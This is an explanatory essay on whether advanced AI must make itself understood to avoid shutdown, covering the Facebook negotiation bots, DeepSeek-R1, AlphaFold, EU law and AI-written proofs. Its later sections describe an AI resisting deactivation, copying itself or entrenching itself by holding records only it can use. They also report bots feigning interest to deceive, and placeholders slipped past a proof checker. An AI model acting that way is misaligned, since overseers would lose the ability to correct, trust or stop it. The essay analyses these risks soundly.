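# Must an advanced AI be able to communicate with humans to survive, and what would that mean for AI that explains its findings?

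## The claim that an AI must make itself understood to keep running

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results that their operators did not foresee and sometimes cannot understand. The shutdown argument holds that human control is a safeguard in this situation, because people would switch off a system whose outputs meant nothing to them. An advanced AI would therefore have to make itself understood to keep running. If the argument is sound, AI that explains its discoveries will emerge more or less by itself, because systems that don't will not stay in use. Otherwise, people will have to ask for explanations and check them.

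The question is older than today's AI. Programmers who built medical advice software in the 1970s already assumed that physicians would not accept a program that could not justify its advice. Philosophers had asked even earlier whether people could understand a mind unlike their own. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him.

### What there is to understand

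Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units and the connections between them. A training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection over many examples until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. When the network processes an input, each unit takes on a value, and the patterns of these values are called activations. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and today's assistants and agents are built on language models.

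Researchers can record every activation in an AI system without knowing what the numbers represent. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a pattern from understanding what it represents, two tasks that the field often treats as one. A researcher may reliably locate a pattern, alter it and measure how the system's behaviour changes, yet still be unable to say in human terms what distinction the pattern marks. Some patterns are easy to name. Removing one known pattern from a language model's activations makes the model refuse far fewer requests. Researchers call this pattern refusal, a word they already had before they looked for it. There may be no such word for a machine concept, which is a distinction that an AI system has learned and uses.

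A system's outputs are its final products, such as a label, a chess move, a chemical formula or a page of English. People can interpret an output (know what it means), verify it (establish that it is correct) or use it (act on it), and these are separate achievements. Suppose a system prints the formula of a compound and predicts that the compound will kill a certain bacterium. A laboratory can make and test the compound, and after trials a hospital can prescribe it, even if nobody knows why it works or what in the data led the system to it. Everyone involved has interpreted the output in the modest sense that they could read the formula. But they lack an explanation, meaning a statement in a shared language that would let its reader judge new cases correctly, such as which related compounds would also work.

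### The argument in steps

The shutdown argument has no standard statement. The version below is a reconstruction from works that each defend some part of it.

1. Humans control whether the system runs.
2. They keep it running only if its outputs are of use to them.
3. Outputs that they cannot interpret are of no use to them.
4. So the system must communicate in terms that they understand, or it will stop running.

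The closest claim to this one appears in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015), which sets out a plan for teaching a machine language in a simulated "kindergarten". The paper calls it "senseless" to build a machine for complex operations if people can neither tell it what the operations are for nor understand its output. This is roughly premises 2 and 3 from a builder's point of view. However, only the input and output have to be in language, and the paper makes no claim about the form of the machine's internal reasoning. People must be able to understand the answer, but the passage doesn't require that they be able to follow how the machine reached it.

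Premise 3 is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that people must know what an output says, it is close to a truism. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, point out that doctors want a diagnostic system to tell them whether a tumour is malignant or benign, and that an answer in other categories would not address their question. If the premise means that people must know why an output is right, it is much stronger and may well be false, as the example of the untheorised drug suggests. Yet an AI would have to explain its findings only on the stronger reading, since the weaker one requires only that people can understand its answers.

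Researchers have written about Premise 1 directly. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists the claim that people can simply turn off a misbehaving AI among the most common arguments of those who doubt that AI is dangerous. It replies that people may not know when to turn the system off, particularly if it deceives them, and that a system able to copy itself is harder to turn off.

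Step 4 is too strong even if all three premises are granted. The premises show at most that enough of a system's outputs must be interpretable to make it worth running, and a system could meet that condition while many of its results stayed obscure. Some results may be impossible for people to understand. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. If Yampolskiy is right and every output had to be understood, no advanced AI could keep running, which is not what the shutdown argument is meant to prove.

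The premises also don't specify who must do the communicating. The survey quotes a sceptic who, impressed by the translation software of 2015, expected AI translators to let people talk easily with any superintelligence. That forecast may be far too confident, but the premises allow the arrangement it describes, in which one system makes the discovery and another system, or a human specialist, puts it into words.

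### What communicating would take

Step 4 also depends on the meaning of "communicate", which is more precise in linguistics than in the argument. Noam Chomsky had used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Around 1970, the anthropologist and linguist Dell Hymes objected that a person who knew only which sentences were grammatical would be a social misfit, since speakers also have to know when to speak, to whom and in what manner. He used "communicative competence" for the wider ability to use a language so that a particular audience understands. In 1980, Michael Canale and Merrill Swain, who worked on second-language teaching, divided it into grammatical, sociolinguistic and strategic competence, and Canale later split off discourse competence as a fourth part.

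Cappelen and Dever describe a case that shows what each part would require of an AI with a discovery to report. Average lifespans in a community are falling, and nobody can explain why. An AI system searches hospital records, weather patterns, court rulings and traffic data, and finds a decisive factor.

Grammatical competence is the ability to state the finding in well-formed sentences that use words in their ordinary senses, so that "exposure" does not mean infection in one line and poverty in the next. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections, did a simple version of this by translating its internal rules into English. Language models do it easily. But Cappelen and Dever warn that an output can look like English without meaning what it would mean in English. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not be saying that Lucie is high risk, because that depends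 on what determines the meaning of its outputs, which is disputed.

A system with sociolinguistic competence suits what it says to the listener and the occasion. A mayor who asks why people are dying probably wants to know what to close or clean up. An epidemiologist who asks the same question may want the evidence against rival causes. MYCIN often failed to make such distinctions. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the program's developers, some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what the conversation had already covered.

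Discourse competence is the ability to keep a longer exchange coherent. If the epidemiologist then asks "does it affect children too?", the system has to identify what "it" refers to, and must still refer to the same factor ten answers later. MYCIN could not follow a dialogue in this way, so its users had to spell out every question in full.

Strategic competence covers the repairs that speakers make when they lack a word or the listener is lost. The lifespan case may need a good deal of it, because the factor may not fit categories such as disease or violence, and human language may have no predicate for it. Cappelen and Dever call this alien content. The system could still point to instances (some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, a recent high-pressure system) and then ask the epidemiologist to sort new cases to check whether they had understood the idea. Mikolov and colleagues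 imagine a research assistant that uses a milder form of this skill when it asks how much mathematics its user knows before recommending any reading.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that the receiver's understanding completes an act of communication, and infers that an algorithm can take part without understanding anything itself. On the same view, a system that fully understood its own discovery would not have communicated it if no listener could apply it afterward.

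### Three readings of "need"

"An AI needs to communicate" may mean that operators select systems that communicate, that a system with goals would be driven to communicate, or that designers ought to build systems that do. Each claim needs different evidence, and the shutdown argument tends to shift between them.

On the filter reading, operators discard systems they cannot understand, so the ones that remain are those that communicate. This can happen even if the systems want nothing. A survey of 200 physicians by MYCIN's developers offers some support, since the physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable computer consultant. That preference makes sense because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, but people do not always act on their stated preferences.

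Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a more general reason to expect such a filter. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, and they usually see only a small part of anyone's past performance. Signs of understanding, such as a principled explanation, are a quick indicator that someone will also cope with unfamiliar cases. By the same logic, the indicator should matter less where a long and varied track record is easy to get, as it often is with software. Queloz and Beckmann add that the need to demonstrate understanding and pass it on helps push human knowledge towards short, statable principles. A system trained only for predictive accuracy lacks this pressure and will tend towards what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to read. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) claims more bluntly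 that neural systems perform better precisely because they don't have to be explainable.

Whether an AI must communicate with humans to survive depends on how developers select which agents to deploy. *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?* argues that people will adopt AI agents only if the agents can establish mutual understanding with them, but that the usual selection process ignores this ability. Developers train an agent on a dataset or in a simulator, test it on new tasks with no human involved, and deploy whichever version succeeds most often. The essay concludes that this process will not produce communicative skill unless someone deliberately tests for it. It makes an exception for chatbots, whose task is conversation. Chatbots now account for most of the AI that the public encounters, but far less of the AI that searches for drugs or steers machinery.

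On the motive reading, the AI has its own goals and beliefs about the people around it. It can achieve nothing while switched off, so it has a reason to keep its operators satisfied, and making itself understood is only one way to do that. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, starts from the same incentive but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a superintelligent system might resist deactivation, spread copies of itself until there was no central switch, or hide its existence. None of these requires humans to understand the system, and if they succeed, premise 1 no longer holds. Even a system that chose to talk would gain as much from operators who wrongly believed they understood it as from operators who did.

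On the design reading, an AI must communicate because its builders require it to. This reading is the best supported of the three, although it has the least to do with survival. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* proposes that users control the machine's motivation through the same channel they use to talk to it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) likewise treats understanding AI and controlling it as a single problem of communicating concepts between humans and machines.

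Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined an expert system as one that gives advice and can explain it on demand, and called explanation the key clause in the customer's specification. Michie allowed that a system that decides well but cannot explain itself might still be "a software product of great value", though it would not count as an expert system.

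Michie gave one example of machine-made rules that an expert could understand and one of rules that an expert could not. In the first, a computer derived rules from 307 diagnosed soybean plants and misclassified only one of 376 test plants. The project's plant pathologist, whose own rules were 83 per cent accurate at first and 93 per cent after much more work, could read the machine's rules and adopted them as reference material. In the second, a program had to recognise when a knight was lost in a chess endgame. From 715 example positions, a computer took 34 seconds to produce a decision procedure that was as accurate as the best hand-built program and ran five times as fast, but a chess master who looked at it could not understand it. Michie thought people could tolerate such a black box in some applications but not in the control of a nuclear power station, so even a firm advocate of explanation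 made the requirement depend on the stakes.

### A world where nobody explains

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a society in which the shutdown argument would not apply. His story, published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, now dominate science and share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot use. The journals print translations that baffle even the most brilliant human readers. Human scientists now work as interpreters, deciphering the translated papers and taking metahuman devices apart to work out the physics behind them.

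Nobody in the story denies the benefits of metahuman science. Some of the human scientists study a metahuman particle collider from a distance with a portable neutrino detector, which is also a metahuman device, and they don't understand how either one works. They use the detector without an explanation of it, which contradicts the stronger version of premise 3. The story has no bearing on premise 1, since the metahumans are enhanced people, not AI, and nobody can switch them off. Because the story is fiction, it can show only that this kind of dependence is conceivable.

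*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023), a doctoral thesis on machines that learn the language in which they explain, opens by quoting Chiang and rejecting the gloomy reading. Norelli calls science "the art of explaining nature to humans" and writes that "there is no science beyond our language", adding in a footnote that language evolves to meet new needs. The introduction applies the same standard to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Knowledge counts as knowledge only if it can reach us, and AlphaGo cannot write a book that would help people play better. This is a defensible view of what science is for, but it does not support the shutdown argument. It settles by definition that an unexplained result is not science but leaves open whether anyone would give the result up, and the neutrino detector works whichever definition of science we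 use.

Chiang's humans do reject the incomprehensible in one case. Parents who let a metahuman child use neural transfer watch the child grow beyond their understanding, and the share of parents who choose the therapy that creates metahumans has fallen almost to zero. Their choice limits the creation of new metahumans, but metahuman science continues.

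## Do people switch off systems they cannot understand?

Facebook researchers say they changed a chatbot experiment because it was producing bots that could not do the job. In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two of the bots for inventing their own language, which made this seem like a real case of people switching off AI they could not understand.

### The Facebook chatbots

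In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues wanted a program that could bargain with people in English. In their game, two players see the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and have to agree on how to divide them. Each player has a private list of values, so a hat may be worth five points to one and nothing to the other. If they reach no deal, or afterwards disagree about what the deal was, both score zero. The team collected 5,808 dialogues between human players and trained a neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that led to a higher score.

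The bots' language drifted in some early experiments, where both bots learned from bargaining with each other and only the deal counted towards the score. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, as saying that there was "no reward to sticking to English language". After thousands of conversations, the bots were using English words in ways that people don't. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates this as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Batra explained that repetition could stand for number, so saying "the" five times might mean the bot wanted five copies of something. The code was therefore not beyond human understanding, and some of the negotiations in it ended in a deal.

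*Deal or No Deal?* mentions the bots' drift away from English only briefly and doesn't print the garbled exchange that later became famous. To prevent the drift, the researchers held one bot fixed as an imitator of human players and let only the other learn. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, they gave the learner a round of training on the human dialogues, which pulled its wording back towards English. Mike Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots drifted, but that nobody had panicked and the project had continued. He added that if changing an experiment's parameters counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher would be doing it whenever they stopped a job on a machine. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so a private code was useless to them however well it worked between bots.

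The bots that the team kept wrote readable English, but their partners could not infer the bots' aims from it. Lewis and colleagues found many cases in which a bot feigned interest in an item worth nothing to it and later conceded the item as a "compromise". Few of the human players seemed to realise that they were dealing with a machine, but they did notice stubbornness. The imitating bot reached a deal in about 77 per cent of its dialogues with people. The most strongly goal-driven version did so in only 57 per cent, because people often preferred scoring nothing to giving in to it, even though they could follow every sentence it wrote.

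The story grew over about six weeks. Facebook's AI laboratory described the work in a blog post in June 2017, and a design magazine published an undramatic account of the drift in mid-July. The next day, the entrepreneur Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Snopes thinks it was probably no coincidence that the two stories spread at the same time. Quartz quotes a headline claiming that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked an Australian television channel for declaring an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Independent kept the headline *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) but amended the article to explain that the programs had not been doing the work required and that fear had played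 no part.

The same article mentions a counterexample. Google had reported that the network behind its Translate service had developed its own internal language, which it used to translate between human languages. Google was happy with this and let it continue. People who use Translate see only the translated text, never the internal language.

### What legibility cost DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek found a similar drift in a far more capable system and measured some of the performance lost by correcting it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team trained the first, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. They put no other constraint on the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of thought would limit the model.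 During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, its reasoning was hard to read. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one passage, probably because most of the text in its earlier training was in those two languages.

The team made readability a goal for the second model, R1. They began with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language. If the target is English and 150 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.75. They added this to the reward for a correct answer. When they later collected examples for another round of training, they threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

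To test the reward, the team trained a smaller model, with about seven billion adjustable connections, with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly worse. The team accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. Of the full-sized models, R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8 per cent against 77.9) and clearly lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). These scores cannot show how much the reward affected performance, because the two models differ in much more than this one reward.

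DeepSeek published R1-Zero alongside R1 even though R1-Zero was hard to read. The training procedure could automatically check its answers to competition problems, whatever language the working was in. DeepSeek's willingness to give up some accuracy for legibility supports the design reading of the shutdown argument (that AI will communicate because its builders require it to). But the loss in this test was small, and the result doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done if readable reasoning had reduced the model's accuracy by a third. The reward is also a crude measure, because reasoning entirely in English earns the full score even if nobody can follow it or it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

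### Readable but withdrawn, opaque but in use

Meta, Facebook's parent company, took the public demonstration of its Galactica system offline even though the system wrote clear English, which is evidence against the idea that people switch systems off mainly because they cannot understand them. Galactica, released in November 2022, was a language model for science whose training collection included more than 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes. Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles, and it produced orderly prose with formulas and references. Scientists who tried it soon found that it made things up, including a history of bears in space and papers that it credited to real researchers. Meta ended the demonstration after three days but left the model available to researchers. Nobody had complained that Galactica was hard to understand.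 Its fluency made the problem worse, because it wrote false statements in the same confident style as true ones.

AlphaFold is the opposite case. This neural network from Google DeepMind predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. In 2020 it entered a contest to predict structures that laboratories had already measured but the organisers had held back, and many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as the measurements. Its public database has grown to more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

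Nobody can state the rules by which AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape, although DeepMind has published its code. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that a whole language model could in principle be written out as one enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. The same is true of AlphaFold, yet biologists use it anyway. They can read its output, a list of atomic positions, and a confidence score for each part of the structure shows them where to be careful. When a prediction matters enough, a laboratory can check it by measuring the protein. AlphaFold meets the weaker reading of premise 3, which requires people to know what an output means, but not the stronger one, which also requires them to know why it is right.

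Commercial recommender systems, which choose the next film, video or product to show someone, stay in use with far less checking. Two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of hours streamed, and that together with other personalisation they saved the company more than a billion dollars a year. Viewers don't need to know why a film was recommended. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, and the company can tell from viewing figures whether the system works overall. Those figures don't measure harm to people outside the transaction, as when a video feed steers viewers towards false medical advice.

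### What the law requires

The law requires some AI systems to be interpretable, whether or not their operators ask for it. The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (listed in Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that build these systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

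Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people affected by certain AI-based decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

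Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Other GDPR articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the newer right to an explanation also covers decisions in which a human takes part. If a bank clerk merely approves a scoring program's recommendation, the decision may therefore fall outside Article 22 but still require an explanation under Article 86.

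The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules days before they were due to apply.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and the right to information about the logic involved | Whoever decides how to use the personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
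| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, because the amended *Article 113* sets that as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. It is less clear how much use the right will be before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, by October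 2026.

These provisions support the shutdown argument better than anything in the Facebook affair, since a national authority can order a non-compliant system off the market. But they require less than the argument needs. Article 13 is about interpreting an output, and a company can meet that duty without knowing how the network computed it. Article 86 covers only the main elements of one decision about one person. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR similarly in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not count as an explanation, and suggested that the company might instead tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would let the customer judge new cases, and it requires no insight into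 the rest of the system.

### When it pays to keep a system running

A simple calculation shows how understanding enters an operator's decision. Let p be the operator's trust in an output, meaning the probability that they give to its being right. Let V be the gain if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Acting on the output then brings pV − (1 − p)L on average, and switching the system off brings nothing. The operator should keep the system if

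pV > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (V + L).

Suppose a correct output gains the operator 100 and a wrong one loses 900. For the system to be worth keeping on, p must be above 900/1,000, or 0.9. At p = 0.8, the average result is 80 − 180 = −100, so the operator should switch the system off. At p = 0.95, it is 95 − 45 = +50, so the operator should keep it on.

Understanding can change two of the terms in the formula, although it is not a term itself. If nobody knows what an output means, nobody can act on it and V is zero. The Facebook bots' private code was useless for talking to people for this reason. An explanation can also raise p, as when a doctor reads the grounds for a diagnosis and finds them sound. In the example, an explanation that raised p from 0.8 to 0.95 would be enough to keep the system switched on.

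A test can make a system worth using without explaining how it works. Suppose acting on a right output gains 100 and acting on a wrong one loses 900. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are right, acting on all of them loses 100,000. Now add an independent test that passes every right output and catches four out of five wrong ones. It rejects 160 outputs and passes 840, of which 40 are wrong, so an output that passes has a probability of about 0.95 of being right. Acting only on those outputs gains 44,000, less the cost of the test. Laboratory measurements provide this kind of test for AlphaFold, and computer programs that check mathematical proofs provide it for AI mathematics. The test must be independent, because one that shares the system's blind spots will pass the errors it should catch.

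The stakes matter as much as trust. For a film recommendation, where a mistake might lose a tenth of what a success gains, the threshold is about 0.09, so the system can be wrong most of the time and still be worth using. Michie's refusal to accept a black box in a nuclear power station fits the same formula, because L, the loss from a mistake, is enormous there. Galactica failed because p was too low, since its users could not tell the sound passages from the invented ones without checking each of them.

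The formula describes what an operator will do, which may be unwise because p is the operator's belief and can be wrong. If a persuasive but false explanation raises p to 0.95 when only 80 per cent of outputs are right, the operator expects to gain 50 per output but loses 100 on average. A bad test can also mislead the operator, but its error rate is easier to measure, by running it on outputs already known to be right or wrong.

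### Why an opaque system may keep running anyway

The calculation assumes an operator who gives up nothing by stopping, bears all the losses, acts alone and controls the switch. Any of these assumptions can fail, which weakens the shutdown argument.

Switching off a system usually causes losses of its own. A hospital that has relied on a diagnostic system for ten years may have nobody left who can do the work without it. An operator who loses 100 a month by keeping a system will still keep it if doing without it would cost 150. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on American mathematics, warns that an AI adviser on finance or military logistics may be "right often enough to become indispensable" while its reasoning remains inaccessible. A defender of the shutdown argument can answer that people come to depend on systems that have served them well, and that a long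 record of success is a good reason for a high p. But the record covers only the situations that have come up so far, and it gives the operator a reason to stop asking for explanations. Park proposes to keep training people who could trace a failure to its source, as automated water plants keep engineers who understand water chemistry. He would also require AI systems to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that independent tools can check.

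Profit distorts the decision when the operator keeps the gains and others bear losses. If the operator in the earlier example bears only 300 of the 900 that an error costs, then at p = 0.8 it gains 80 − 60 = 20 per output on average and keeps the system, although everyone together still loses 100. Lawmakers can move the loss back to the operator. Under the AI Act, breaches of most high-risk duties carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the pressure to switch off then comes from a law that somebody has to write and enforce.

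One operator's refusal to run a system also doesn't stop others from running it. Batra told Kahn that he would not put OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on any sensitive device, and called it a "security nightmare". Other people were already running it, and their agents filled Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* recalls the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed. The risk grows with the number of operators. If ten companies each have an independent one-in-ten chance of overrating a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them runs it is about 65 per cent.

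Legible systems could still come to dominate without everyone rejecting the alternatives, because a system that most hospitals reject will earn less and attract less development than one they accept. This argument works for products whose makers need many customers. It works less well for a system that is valuable to a single determined user, or for a model whose developer has published it for download, because nobody can recall the copies. A law that binds every company in a market partly solves this problem, but only within that market.

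Loss of control is the most serious objection, because the others assume that operators can stop a system, and operators who can no longer do so cannot select for anything. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* says the Act does not address AI that escapes human control and calls the practical value of such mechanisms debatable. Operators also need to know when to use them. Kahn thinks that future agents that keep learning while they cooperate with one another would quite likely develop private codes that people struggle to monitor, much as the Facebook bots did.

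The best reply is to limit the shutdown argument to systems that companies can stop, such as today's film recommenders and protein predictors. The argument may apply to these systems even if it would fail for a superintelligence. But its defenders then cannot offer it as a safeguard against the systems that worry people most, because it assumes that people have control, and those systems might take that control away.

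Even when people can switch an AI off, one that wanted to keep running could make a shutdown disruptive instead of explaining itself. It could, for instance, take over work whose human experts then retire, or keep essential records in a form that only it can use. Being hard to understand would help, because people cannot easily replace a system when they don't know how it does its job.

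## AI proofs that can be checked without being understood

Mathematics has the strictest independent test of any field that uses AI. A computer program can check a proof step by step, and a proof that passes is correct whether or not anybody understands it. In 2026, AI systems produced a series of proofs on well-known open problems, and mathematicians had to work out what else they wanted from a result they could already trust.

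### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user first defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself. The proof takes two even numbers, r + r and s + s, and uses the rules for reordering and regrouping sums to show that their total equals (r + s) + (r + s), which fits the definition. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Users can mark a gap with the word "sorry", but Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. If the kernel has no bugs, nobody needs to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof.

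A proof can pass this test without showing why the theorem holds. For example, one proof that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000 just adds them, and Lean can confirm each addition. Another uses squares of dots. Adding 3 dots around two sides of a single dot makes a two-by-two square, adding 5 more makes a three-by-three square, and so on, so the first n odd numbers always fill an n-by-n square. Lean accepts this proof too once somebody has put it into symbols. Only the second proof is an explanation in the sense used here, because its reader also knows that the first 101 odd numbers add up to 10,201.

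Lean also checks a proof only against the statement and definitions it is given. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park describes two attempts to put the disproof into Lean. The first failed because Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. The second team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest results the argument depends on. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and its assumptions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

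### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians were arguing about unreadable proofs long before AI could write them. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer. They supposed that some maps needed a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. The computer checked each arrangement and showed that a map containing it could not be the smallest. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computing, and no person could repeat it by hand.

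Some early critics worried about mistakes in the program or in the long hand-checked part. In 2005, Georges Gonthier answered them with a complete proof in Coq, another proof assistant. By then, the Fields medalist William Thurston had argued that the controversy was more about people wanting to understand why the theorem was true than about whether it was. Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. Gonthier's proof did not advance that understanding, but mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway and went on using computers.

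### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. Finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points (all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP) takes about n³ steps. After decades without a real improvement, researchers assumed that nobody could lower these exponents, and they used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

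Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The result matters because it shows that the assumption was false, but the practical gain is negligible. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1 per cent of the steps even if the method had no overhead.

The algorithm came from an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead developed a faster algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them.

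The two computer scientists then worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the model's argument. They replaced one part of it with results that specialists already knew, and derived further consequences. Anthropic used a model to certify the paper's main results in Lean only after the paper was finished. The certificate therefore covers a version that people had already reworked, and it added confidence to an argument that at least two people understood.

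Their paper gives a reason why the algorithm works. Both problems reduce to computing a small selection of entries in a very large table, where each entry is a sum of products. For these tables, it is too slow to compute the wanted entries one by one or to use a known shortcut for the whole table. The new algorithm starts from a shortcut that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this with other shortcuts and failed. They trace the success to special properties of an older algebraic identity that Coppersmith used. Readers can use their explanation to judge whether the algorithm would help with other problems. For instance, the algorithm also speeds up a standard way of comparing tree-shaped data, but gives no faster way to tell whether three of n points lie on one line.

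Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the central step easier still, at the price of smaller savings. Suppose the wanted entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Add a third pair, p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, so that the three q's sum to zero. Then, for any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃,

Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂,

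where j runs from 1 to 3. Each bracket multiplies out to (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ. When the three brackets are summed, the first terms cancel against the subtracted product and the second terms vanish because the q's sum to zero, which leaves the wanted entry.

This identity replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that different entries share six of the seven products. 6ᵏ shared products are enough for k × 6ᵏ⁻¹ entries. If k is 96 and a quarter of the entries are wanted, there is a quarter of a shared product per wanted entry. Each entry also needs one product of its own, so the total is 1.25 multiplications instead of two, and repeating the method on larger blocks compounds the reduction. A computer can confirm the identity by multiplying it out. Someone who understands the purpose of the third pair can also look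 for other identities that would serve the same purpose.

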